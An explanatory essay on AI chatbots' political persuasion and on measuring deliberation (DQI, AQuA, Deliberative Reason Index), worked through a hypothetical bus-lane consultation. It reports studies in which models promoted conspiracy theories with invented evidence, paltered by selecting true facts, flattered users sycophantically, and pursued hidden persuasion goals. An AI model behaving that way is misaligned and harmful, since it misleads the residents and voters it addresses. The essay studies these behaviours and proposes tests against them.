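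In a study that *Nature* published in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that both versions moved support towards their candidate by about two to three points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was larger among people who initially supported the other candidate. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in the two previous elections. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

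David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect". Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign. But in a similar experiment the researchers ran on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits. A bus lane is probably more like the ballot measure, because few residents have spent years identifying with one side.

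The AI had instructions to keep to the facts, and most of its claims were accurate. But in the United States, Canada and Poland, the versions supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. An organiser who tests an agent on one side of a question therefore cannot assume it will be equally accurate on the other.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* the same month, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes such an agent persuasive. The 76,977 participants, all UK adults, each talked with one of 19 language models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation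 lasted nine minutes, and the average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points.

| Change to the model | Effect on opinion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 points | In one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions |
| Having a second model choose the reply most likely to persuade | +2.3 points in open models | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
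| Using GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of the one from August 2024 | +3.5 points | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.6 points | Larger models were more accurate if their later training was the same |

Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which fits the weak effect of profiling in the Reddit experiment. With every persuasive feature combined, the researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Almost 30 per cent of the claims in those conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

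Using a second model to choose replies is about as close as software comes to Habermas's definition of strategic action. The researchers trained this model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn the system drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. It might send a sound argument, but only because of the predicted effect, and it would have sent an unsound argument instead if that one had a higher prediction.

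The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of packing a conversation with factual claims. That is only partly reassuring for a forum, since an agent can become more persuasive and less accurate even if nobody has asked it to lie.

In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary for *Science*, Argyle judges these trials against Habermas's ideal of the "unforced force of the better argument". She points out that the ideal works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Facts moved people more than stories or moral appeals did, which seems encouraging. But facts may persuade people by their quality or by their number, and only persuasion by quality resembles what Habermas had in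 mind.

Later evidence points to the number of claims as a source of the AI's advantage. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the study with the champion debaters, looked at why the debaters lost. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half each. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Across the groups of speakers, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners' suspicion that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

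The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims amount to one every 23 seconds. A listener is free to question any of them but has no time to, so the agent can fail the test of openness to question even if it answers everything anyone asks. A forum could easily reduce this problem by limiting an agent on Station Road to about fifty words per post, with a pause of a minute or two between posts. The agent would then lose much of the advantage it gets from volume but keep any it gets from having good reasons.

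Not every result fits this explanation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people on the US minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. The chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. Telling the models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Opinions changed most in conversations where the model suggested a concrete action, such as calling a representative, though a model may suggest action mainly to people who are already changing their minds.

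Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. If the council receives many comments in favour of the lane after an agent arrives, it should not conclude that the agent has convinced anybody.

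The timing of a consultation matters too. In a follow-up with the debater study's participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human speakers' effect was no longer detectable. A poll the day after a persuasive conversation would measure opinion while the effect was near its peak. The council could ask residents for their views again some weeks after the agent has stopped posting, and decide then.

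*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of reversing an AI's goal. In the study, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned to an AI that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. With an ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. Arguing for the truth gave the model no significant advantage. Participants rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the conspiracy, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they half believed.

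The researchers then told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory remained about as effective as before, but arguing for one now raised belief by only 4.6 points. In 15 per cent of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and it often argued against the theory instead as it set out the facts. In another experiment, they gave four newer models permission to invent evidence.

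| Model told to promote a conspiracy theory | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

Developers can evidently build a model that resists such a goal, but three of the four had not. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. However, they had this conversation immediately after the first, and residents who read a false claim may never see a correction that comes days later.

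The remaining 4.6 points are the most relevant to Station Road, because the model achieved them mostly with true statements. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, misleading people by selecting and arranging facts. An agent promoting the lane can mention only the six minutes in term, while an agent opposing it can mention only the three minutes in the holidays, and fact-checkers would pass both.

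The organisers can expose such selection by running the agent twice with the same documents and opposite goals, then comparing the facts each version reports. Residents most need to see the facts that only one version reports. An agent that argues well for either side is not necessarily deceiving anybody, any more than a barrister is. Its one-sided case may even help residents if they know its brief and somebody is putting the other side. Arguing in this way is open strategic action, but it becomes manipulation when the agent presents the case as its balanced view of the evidence.

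### Changing the arguments

An agent that offers reasons should also respond to them. Many language models seem to do so readily, but this may only be sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants often gave up correct answers when a user simply expressed doubt. They traced this partly to training on human preferences, since people tend to prefer answers that match their own views. The assistants they tested are long out of date, but the incentive to please users remains. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much.

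Conceding a point can therefore also be strategic in the functional sense. If a resident objects and the agent agrees because agreement earns approval, it has responded to her displeasure rather than to her reason for objecting. She may leave feeling that she won the argument without having learned anything about whether she was right.

The organisers could test this with four objections to the claim of six minutes. Two would give measured arrival times that contradict it, one politely and one angrily. The other two, again one polite and one angry, would give no evidence. An agent that yields to all four is pleasing people, and one that yields to none has a fixed position. An agent that yields only to the two with arrival times is at least behaving as one open to reasons would. The organisers should then check what it posts next, because it may concede the point to the person who raised it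 and go on repeating "six minutes" to everyone else.

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Belief Engine* that a transcript cannot show why an agent changed its position. An agent that sounds more moderate may have accepted the evidence, drifted out of its assigned role, echoed the other speaker, or slid back towards a bias from its training. They therefore keep the agent's position outside the language model that writes its messages. A separate program, the Belief Engine, picks out the arguments in each incoming message, gives each a strength between 0 and 1, and stores them. It calculates the agent's position from this record by a fixed rule and instructs the language model to express that position.

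The rule has two settings. Anchoring, *a*, weights the arguments the agent starts with, and uptake, *u*, weights those it meets later. An argument of strength *s* gets the factor 1 + *s* × *a* if the agent started with it, or 1 + *s* × *u* if it met the argument later. The program in effect multiplies the factors of the arguments in favour and divides by the factors of those against. If the result is *R*, the position is (*R* − 1)/(*R* + 1), which runs from −1 for complete opposition to +1 for complete support. Yang and colleagues write the same rule as a sum of logarithms.

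Suppose the bus-lane agent starts with two arguments in favour, of strengths 0.8 and 0.6, and anchoring is 0.5. The factors are 1.4 and 1.3, so *R* is 1.82 and the position is 0.29, which is mild support. A resident then raises an objection of strength 0.9. If uptake is 1, the program divides *R* by 1.9 and the position falls to −0.02, which is almost neutral. If uptake is 0.2, it divides *R* by 1.18 and the position is still 0.21. When two arguments on the same side are nearly identical, the program counts only the stronger one, so forty accounts with the same objection would move the agent about as far as one.

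The settings worked as intended. In debates on compulsory voting, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini began strongly in favour, at about 0.93. It finished at 0.81 with the lowest uptake and at −0.49 with the highest. In a separate trial, pairs of agents began on opposite sides, 1.5 points apart. Pairs using the Belief Engine finished 0.53 apart, based on another model's scoring of their messages, while pairs given a simple instruction to reconsider after each message finished 1.12 apart. The researchers had decided in advance how far arguments should move the Belief Engine pairs, so the smaller gap does not show that those pairs reasoned better. The Belief Engine's advantage is that anyone can look up which argument moved an agent and by how much.

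Yang and colleagues also applied the rule to records of 2,495 people who had discussed various topics online. It predicted their final opinions only slightly better than assuming that nobody's opinion had changed, with a typical error of 0.466 compared with 0.489. More than half had not changed their opinions. Of those who had, 542 moved in the direction of the arguments they had received and 400 moved the other way. Some of the 400 may have had good reasons that the software missed, but a strict test of changing position for reasons would evidently fail many people. The council can still hold an agent to a stricter standard than a neighbour, because the agent's operator chose how it would respond.

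A Belief Engine on Station Road would let residents see that an objection had lowered the agent's support for the lane from 0.29 to 0.21. They might then dispute the strength it gave that objection. One of the program's scoring methods was trained on crowd ratings of written arguments, and Yang and colleagues warn that such scores can reflect the outlook of the people and data behind them. The eighty-year-old who cannot stand at a bus stop for twenty minutes might get a low score for saying so. She could at least see the score, whereas an ordinary chatbot could discount her comment without leaving any trace.

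### Where developers draw the line

AI developers have their own rules about manipulation. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 forbids Claude to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their capacity to reason. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only if the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution adds that if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This resembles Habermas's view that manipulation depends on concealment.

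The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counts selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering, so the rule would cover an agent that decided on its own to mention only the six minutes. It also tells models not to flatter users or change the facts in an answer to suit the phrasing of a question.

Both documents allow some talk that Habermas would call strategic. Anthropic's honesty rules apply to Claude's sincere assertions, so they do not treat a persuasive essay that a user requests as a lie. OpenAI lets its models write persuasive political material for a general audience, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The bus company could therefore ask either model for a one-sided case for the lane. By Habermas's standard, the company can still be acting communicatively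 if it posts the case and lets the outcome depend on whether residents accept its reasons. But if it instructs the agent to keep pressing whatever anyone replies, it is acting strategically, even if every sentence is accurate. The developers' position is reasonable for a general writing tool, since people need help with speeches and leaflets, but the forum must make its own rule about what an agent may do with them.

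In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind draw a distinction closer to Habermas's. They define rational persuasion as influence with transparent goals that gives people relevant facts and lets them reflect, and manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses their ability to reason. They tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. In some conversations it also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, and in others it had instructions not to deceive.

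How often the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. An organiser therefore cannot tell whether an agent is manipulative from the number of minds it has changed. The version told not to deceive also falls short of Habermas's standard, and arguably of the study's own definition of rational persuasion, because its goal was hidden from the people it was talking to.

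Written rules are also a poor guide to how a model will behave. Nobody could have predicted from the two companies' documents that Claude Opus 4.6 would nearly always promote a conspiracy theory when researchers told it to, and that GPT-5.2 usually would not. The council should therefore make testing a condition of taking part, though an operator that refused could still send it written material. Before an agent posts on Station Road, its operator would publish the agent's goal and let the council test it with that goal reversed, with different audiences, and with sound and empty objections. The council would repeat the tests whenever the operator changed the model or the instructions, because two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed so much in persuasiveness and accuracy.

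## Measuring the quality of discussion and of shared reasoning

An agent can pass every test before it posts and still end up in a poor discussion. To judge the Station Road discussion as a whole, the council can score whether people give reasons, show respect and answer one another. It can also survey them before and after to find out whether they have come to a shared understanding of the issue. These two measures can give different results. In one set of experiments, the quality of discussion among AI agents was about the same as among people, but the agents gained much less shared understanding.

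### Scoring a comment by hand

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduces the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), a scoring sheet based on Habermas's discourse ethics, and tries it on a debate in the British House of Commons. Coders check each speech for a demand, meaning a proposal about what decision to make. If a speech contains one, they score it in seven categories.

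On Station Road, each post would count as a speech. Suppose a resident writes: "Build the bus lane. Buses now sit behind queuing cars, so a lane would get patients to the hospital sooner. Drivers would wait longer, which is a fair objection, so let's try it at rush hour first."

| Category | How coders score it | This comment |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0 if an interruption disturbs the speaker, 1 if not | 1 |
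| Level of justification | 0 for no reason, 1 for a reason with no clear link to the demand, 2 for one complete justification, 3 for two or more | 2, because it explains how the lane would speed up the journey |
| Content of justification | 0 for the interests of a group, 1 for neutral, 2 for the common good | 0, because it mentions patients and drivers but not the town as a whole |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0 for only negative remarks, 1 for no explicit remarks, 2 for at least one positive remark | 1 |
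| Respect for other people's demands | The same codes | Not scored if the lane is the only proposal, since the writer supports it |
| Respect for counterarguments | Higher if the speaker takes opposing arguments seriously | High, because it calls the drivers' objection fair |
| Constructive politics | Higher if the speaker looks for a compromise | High, because it suggests a trial |

The comment scored 0 for content only because the writer argued from the needs of particular groups. If she had added that more people travel along Station Road by bus than by car, coders would have given the comment a 2 as well, since one speech can receive both codes. The council should report the categories separately, because a total would hide such details.

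The comment would get the same scores if the bus company's agent had written it. Habermas's ideal includes sincerity, but Steenbergen and colleagues left it out because coders would have to compare what speakers say they want with what they really want, which nobody can observe. The council can judge an agent's sincerity more easily because it can read the agent's instructions. The coders also don't check whether buses sit behind queuing cars, so a dishonest speaker can get a high DQI score for a false claim.

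No fixed score separates good discussion from bad. *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites* compares parliamentary debates with Europolis, where citizens from across Europe discussed policy in small groups. The citizens justified their demands less fully than the politicians did, but only 4 per cent of their speech was disrespectful, compared with 24 per cent in the parliaments. If Station Road's residents give shorter reasons than members of parliament, that is no cause for alarm. It would be more useful to compare their discussion with the council's previous consultations.

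### Letting software do the scoring

Coding several thousand comments by hand takes weeks, so researchers have tried to automate it. Bächtiger and colleagues (2022), in *Research Methods in Deliberative Democracy*, describe an early system called DelibAnalysis. Researchers coded a small sample by hand, usually less than 1 per cent of the material, and the software learned to predict scores for the rest from features such as particular phrases, parts of speech and character count. Its models were generally at least 80 per cent accurate. But a system that relies on length and phrasing could easily overrate an AI agent, which can produce long, well-formed paragraphs on any subject.

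AQuA, a newer system, scores each comment on twenty qualities, such as whether it justifies its claims. *Supporting Online Discussions* (2024) explains how AQuA combines these into one score. The system, trained on experts' judgements, predicts a value for each quality and multiplies it by a weight estimated from non-experts' ratings. It then adds the results and rescales the sum to a range of 0 to 5. The paper also applies the scores on adhocracy+, a platform for public participation, where a module automatically highlights comments that score above a threshold.

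Highlighting good comments is gentler than deleting bad ones, but it gives some people's words more prominence than others'. It also gives operators a reason to write for the score, and an agent can try fifty versions of a comment and post the one that scores best. The council would do better to use AQuA to study the discussion afterwards and leave the order of comments alone.

Other researchers have language models do the coding. Li and colleagues, who tested the chatbot that prepares people for a discussion, had a model score each message on a version of the DQI. They replaced the category for participation with one for engagement to suit online chat. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) uses a model to judge exchanges in committees of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The model scores each exchange 1 or 0, taking into account what came before and after it. Polite talk that only passes on information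 or deals with procedure gets a 0.

That rule would be useful on Station Road. If a resident asks why the council wants another traffic count and the agent replies, "The count will take place in May at both junctions," the exchange gets a 0, even if it is courteous. If the agent replies that the existing count took place in term time and didn't cover the holidays, the exchange can get a 1, because the agent has explained why a new count is necessary. Scoring the question and reply together comes closer to testing openness to question than scoring each comment alone.

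### Counting emotion and stories

The eighty-year-old woman wrote that she cannot stand at a bus stop for twenty minutes, but she made no proposal, so coders using the original DQI would treat her comment as irrelevant and not score it. Iris Young and Lynn Sanders objected to this kind of standard.

Frey, Bhattacharya and colleagues use a broader measure in *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?* (October 2026). They separate the qualities that Habermas's followers have traditionally looked for, such as rationality and civility, from other forms of communication, such as emotion and storytelling. They compared several open-weight language models, then used one to score 64,223 comments from German-language debate about climate change on X. They report that models can reliably identify the second group, even though these forms are rarer and people often express them indirectly.

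Public speakers were mostly civil, rational, constructive and concerned with the common good. Other users were more often uncivil, but they also replied to one another more and used more humour and negative emotion. A traditional scale would simply rate the public speakers higher. By measuring both sets of qualities, the council could also see that the other users did more of the replying that discourse requires.

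This only partly answers the old complaint, because the software can now detect that a comment tells a story but not whether anyone took the story into account. A high count of stories is also not good in itself, as the invented identities on r/changemyview showed.

### What the Deliberative Reason Index measures

Scores for talk don't show whether people learned to reason together. In the same handbook as Bächtiger's chapter, Niemeyer and Veri present a different measure, the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which requires a two-part survey. People first rate how far they agree with a list of considerations, usually 20 to 40 statements taken from public debate. On Station Road, these might include "Hospital patients should not have to depend on a car" and "Shops on this street will close without parking." People then rank five to ten possible decisions, such as a permanent lane, a trial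 or no change.

Two residents should disagree about the decision about as much as they disagree about the considerations. Where this holds across a group, its members share an understanding of how the considerations bear on the options, even if they want different outcomes. Deliberative theorists call this meta-consensus. A driver and a bus passenger can have it while remaining opposed, as long as both can trace their dispute to the weight each gives to parking and journey times.

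Niemeyer and Veri's main example is also a dispute about a road, the Bloomfield Track, which is a rough route through World Heritage rainforest in Queensland, Australia. Twelve people on a citizens' jury discussed whether to upgrade, maintain or close it. Beforehand, they largely agreed that the forest and the nearby reefs needed protection but disagreed widely about what to do. Niemeyer and Veri blame campaigners, whose misleading slogans had drawn attention to a few symbolic points. The group's DRI rose from close to zero before the discussion to 0.49 afterwards. Members had changed their views on the considerations only slightly, but the group had moved from favouring an upgrade to a strong majority for closing the road.

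The DRI shows whether the jurors' preferences had come to fit their own views better, whereas a simple count of changed opinions would show only that jurors had changed their minds. This makes the DRI useful for the test of whether people change position for reasons, although it cannot identify the reason that convinced any particular person.

### A worked example

To calculate the index, researchers compare every pair of people twice, once on the considerations and once on the options. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two people put the items in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

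With five options and no ties, the rank correlation can be calculated by hand. Suppose the hospital porter ranks the options 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a bus passenger ranks them 1, 3, 4, 5, 2. The differences are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 12. Dividing by 20 gives 0.6, and subtracting that from 1 gives a correlation of 0.4. The table adds a driver, and its figures for considerations are assumed to come from the same method.

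| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and passenger | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Passenger and driver | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Porter and driver | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The average gap is 0.3. Doubling it and subtracting the result from 1 gives a DRI of 0.4. A score of 1 would mean that every pair agreed as much on the options as on the considerations. Random answers would tend to produce a score near 0.

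The passenger and the driver disagree more than any other pair, but they have the smallest gap between agreement on what matters and agreement on the options, because both their reasons and their preferences differ. The porter and the driver are puzzling because they mostly agree about what matters but rank the options quite differently. One of them may have misunderstood what the lane would do, or the survey may have left out the consideration that divides them. A mediator could start by asking them about both possibilities.

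The formula in this example, 1 minus twice the average gap, is the one that Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, prints in his study of AI agents. Niemeyer and Veri's original looks different. They plot each pair on a graph, with agreement on considerations along one axis and agreement on options along the other, and measure how far the point lies from the diagonal where the two are equal. This distance is the gap divided by √2. If D is the average distance and λ is the largest average distance possible for the group, then

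DRI = (λ − 2D) / λ

For large groups, Niemeyer and Veri set λ at √2/2, or about 0.71. The square roots then cancel, leaving 1 minus twice the average gap, so Flechtner's formula matches the original.

The difference matters in small groups. For three people, Niemeyer and Veri give a λ of 0.47, which would lower the score in the example from 0.4 to 0.1. The stated range of −1 to 1 also holds only for large groups. Two neighbours who agree completely on the considerations but rank the options in opposite orders have a gap of 2, so the simpler formula gives them a score of −3. The council should therefore use one formula throughout and avoid comparing groups of very different sizes. A score for three people is fine for learning the method but too unstable to publish.

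### How much human groups improve

In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) applied the Deliberative Reason Index to 19 forums, nearly all made up of ordinary citizens. Scores rose in 16 of them. In one Swedish study, scores rose in two groups that held discussions but did not rise substantially in a comparison group that filled in both surveys without discussion.

The increase was largest where organisers first spent time on what the researchers call group building. In its stronger forms, participants write their own rules for the discussion. A coffeehouse keeper could post rules on the wall, but people may take rules more seriously if they wrote them. The council could try this by giving each group half an hour to agree on its rules before discussing buses.

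Conformity is unlikely to explain most of the increase in scores, though it cannot be ruled out in any single group. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that if people gave in to the group only on the decision, their preferences would no longer fit their views on the considerations, and the DRI would fall. Giving in on both would raise the DRI, but participants filled in the surveys privately, and those who went on disagreeing also became more consistent.

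The gains are less dependable than these results suggest. Veri and Niemeyer, in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025), added three Swiss forums and found a significant improvement in only 14 of the 22. Groups did best when they combined group building with a long discussion and little or no voting. Voting, participants with a direct stake, and a strong influence on the final decision were all associated with weaker results. Veri and Niemeyer suspect that people start to act strategically when they expect a vote or have much to gain. With only 22 cases, these patterns are no more than suggestive, but they give the council reason to expect smaller gains from shopkeepers and bus operators than from residents chosen by lot.

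The index also does not measure whether beliefs are true, so a group that accepts the same false figure for the time saved can reason from it very consistently. The score depends heavily on the survey. If the statements are as general as "Safety is important", almost everyone will look consistent from the start. If they leave out the consideration that matters most to wheelchair users, the score will be too low for reasons unrelated to the discussion. People who never filled in the survey have no effect on the score.

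### Five agents in a citizens' assembly

Flechtner used both kinds of measure on AI agents. He took twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies, where people had already answered DRI surveys, and had groups of five agents discuss them for two rounds. The agents ran on five families of models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Some groups received only a brief instruction to deliberate, while others also received norms, such as giving reasons, engaging with other people's arguments and not seeking consensus too early. A third set answered the survey twice with no discussion in between. Each of eleven combinations of models was run five times on every topic under each of the three conditions, for a total of 1,980 runs.

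| Measure | AI groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of talk (AQuA) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.029 with the norms | 0.099 |
| Diversity of views before discussion | about 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 to +0.37 | −1.21 |

The agents talked about as well as the people at Europolis, whose discussions supplied the human figure for AQuA. They justified their views and were hardly ever rude. (Flechtner gives the scale as 0 to 4, whereas *Supporting Online Discussions* uses 0 to 5, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.)

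But the agents' gain in DRI was only about 30 per cent of the human gain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.004 to 0.076 for the agents, so they may have gained nothing, and from 0.026 to 0.196 for the humans. These intervals are wide and overlap, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower than 30 per cent.

The results also varied by topic. The agents improved most, by about 0.24, on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Their scores fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that agents handle practical questions better than disputes about values. This is plausible, but as he acknowledges, it remains a hypothesis because the study covered twelve topics.

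Flechtner measured diversity by treating each participant's survey answers as a point in space and averaging the distances between points. If two people are 3 units apart on one question, 4 units apart on another and identical on the rest, the distance between them is 5. The AI groups started with about a third of the diversity of the human groups. Groups that mixed models from different companies reached about 9.5, still half the human figure. Habermolt's builders also found a sameness in the opinions that agents wrote for different users.

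The transcripts fit these numbers. Agents acknowledged one another, listed balanced considerations and built elaborate policies together, but they seldom defended incompatible positions. Habermas held that to argue is to contradict, and by that standard the discussions contained little argument, which a council judging them only by their AQuA scores would have missed.

### Giving the agents different views

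The agents might have sounded alike simply because they all had the same instructions. Flechtner tested this in a small pilot with 60 discussions, three topics and two models. He sorted the answers of real assembly members into five clusters per topic, had a model describe each cluster's outlook in a paragraph, and gave each of the five agents one of these personas.

The agents now started out more diverse than people, at 27.7 compared with 18.8. But their DRI fell by 0.058, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In the human assemblies on those topics, agreement had risen more on the options than on the considerations. Among the agents, agreement rose on the considerations but stayed the same on the options. Flechtner takes this as a sign that agents adjust their considerations to suit their preferences, while people adjust their preferences to suit their considerations.

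The pilot is too weak to support that conclusion. The agents were instructed to adopt their persona's viewpoint "consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions", which in effect told them not to change their minds. The clusters were also very uneven in size. On one topic they contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, yet each cluster supplied one agent, so one unusual person had as much weight as fourteen others. This weighting probably explains why the agents were more diverse than the assemblies. A better pilot would tell agents what they believe at the start, leave them free to change their minds, and assign personas in proportion to how many people hold each view.

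### How far the results reach

Flechtner's main study has similar problems. In most of its groups, all five agents ran on the same model with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero, so their similar views are unsurprising. Such a group may also have little room to improve, because agents that give almost the same answers to both parts of the survey already score close to 1. The agents also saw their earlier answers when they retook the survey, which may have discouraged them from changing any.

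The human benchmark is also uncertain. It comes from twelve assemblies with 407 respondents, about 34 per assembly, while each AI group had five members. *Deliberative Distortions* examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 Deliberative Polls, events at which a sample of citizens discusses policy in small groups, and found only a faint tendency for views to become more alike. The slight increase in diversity among the AI agents is therefore weak evidence that something went wrong, and their low initial diversity is a much clearer result.

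Flechtner also cites a comparison by Gustavo Kreia Umbelino and Veri, who gave DRI surveys to 54 language models without discussion and compared their answers with those of 526 people. The models scored 0.18 on average and the people 0.34. People clearly outperformed only 23 of the models, and the other 31 did about as well as them. Newer or more powerful models were not consistently better.

Newer work has not yet settled the question. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces another comparison, by Veri and others, which examines whether models can weigh trade-offs and anticipate objections as people do. The October 2026 work by Frey and colleagues and on the C-DQI improves the scoring of talk, but Flechtner's agents fell short on shared reasoning. Models released since late 2025 may do better, and someone should repeat his study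 with them.

Flechtner's groups consisted entirely of agents, so his results provide little evidence about what happens when one agent joins a discussion among residents. They do provide evidence against replacing the residents with simulated ones. Five copies of a model that agree about the lane are closer to one opinion than to five. Flechtner suggests using the DRI as an additional check for AI mediators. Surveying participants before and after a session with the Habermas Machine could help show whether they had come to reason in a common way or had merely liked the same wording.

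### A measuring routine for a forum

Before the discussion opens, the council needs a list of considerations, which researchers traditionally compile from long interviews and media reports. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) proposes automating much of this work. The council could have a model draft 30 statements from residents' letters and the local press, then ask a few drivers, bus passengers, shopkeepers and wheelchair users what is missing. Everyone who signs up would answer the survey privately before reading any comments. A randomly chosen comparison group would answer it too, but join the discussion only after the second survey. The council should also compare those who signed up with the people who use the street.

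During the discussion, the council should save every post, along with when it was posted, whether a resident or an agent wrote it, and any challenges and replies. Two people could then score a sample of about 200 exchanges by hand without knowing which posts came from agents. If software scores the rest, the council should check its accuracy against this sample, separately for formal and informal writing. The council should not show participants the scores until the discussion ends, so that nobody writes to get a better score.

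Everyone answers the survey again afterwards, and once more some weeks later, since the effects of persuasion can fade. The council could add two questions based on the Listening Quality Index, which the political theorist Mary Scudder presents in the same handbook as the DRI. Residents would summarise an argument somebody else made and say whether they felt others had listened to them. These questions also cover people who read everything but posted nothing, whom the DQI leaves out.

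Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2026) have published *deliberr*, a free program that calculates the DRI without requiring users to write code. It also tests whether a score could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the links between people's considerations and their preferences. The program offers an original and an adjusted formula, so the council should note which one it used. The council should also calculate the residents' score without the agents, whose similar answers could distort it.

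| Pattern | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Talk scores are high, but the DRI does not rise | People were polite but did not work through the disagreement |
| Agreement on the options rises, but agreement on considerations does not | People gave in to pressure, or struck a bargain |
| The DRI rises, but views were already similar at the start | The people who disagree never joined |
| The DRI rises as much in the comparison group | News or a campaign caused the change, not the discussion |
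| Drivers and bus passengers each have a high DRI, but the combined score is low | The two groups are talking past each other |
| Residents' rankings move towards an agent's position, but their considerations do not | The agent persuaded people without giving them reasons they accept |

Each pattern also has innocent explanations, and a poor list of statements could produce several of these patterns. Before drawing conclusions, the council should find the pairs of residents with the largest gaps and invite them to explain their answers. If the porter and the driver both say the survey left out the night buses, the survey is at fault, and the council has learned of a consideration to add to the discussion.
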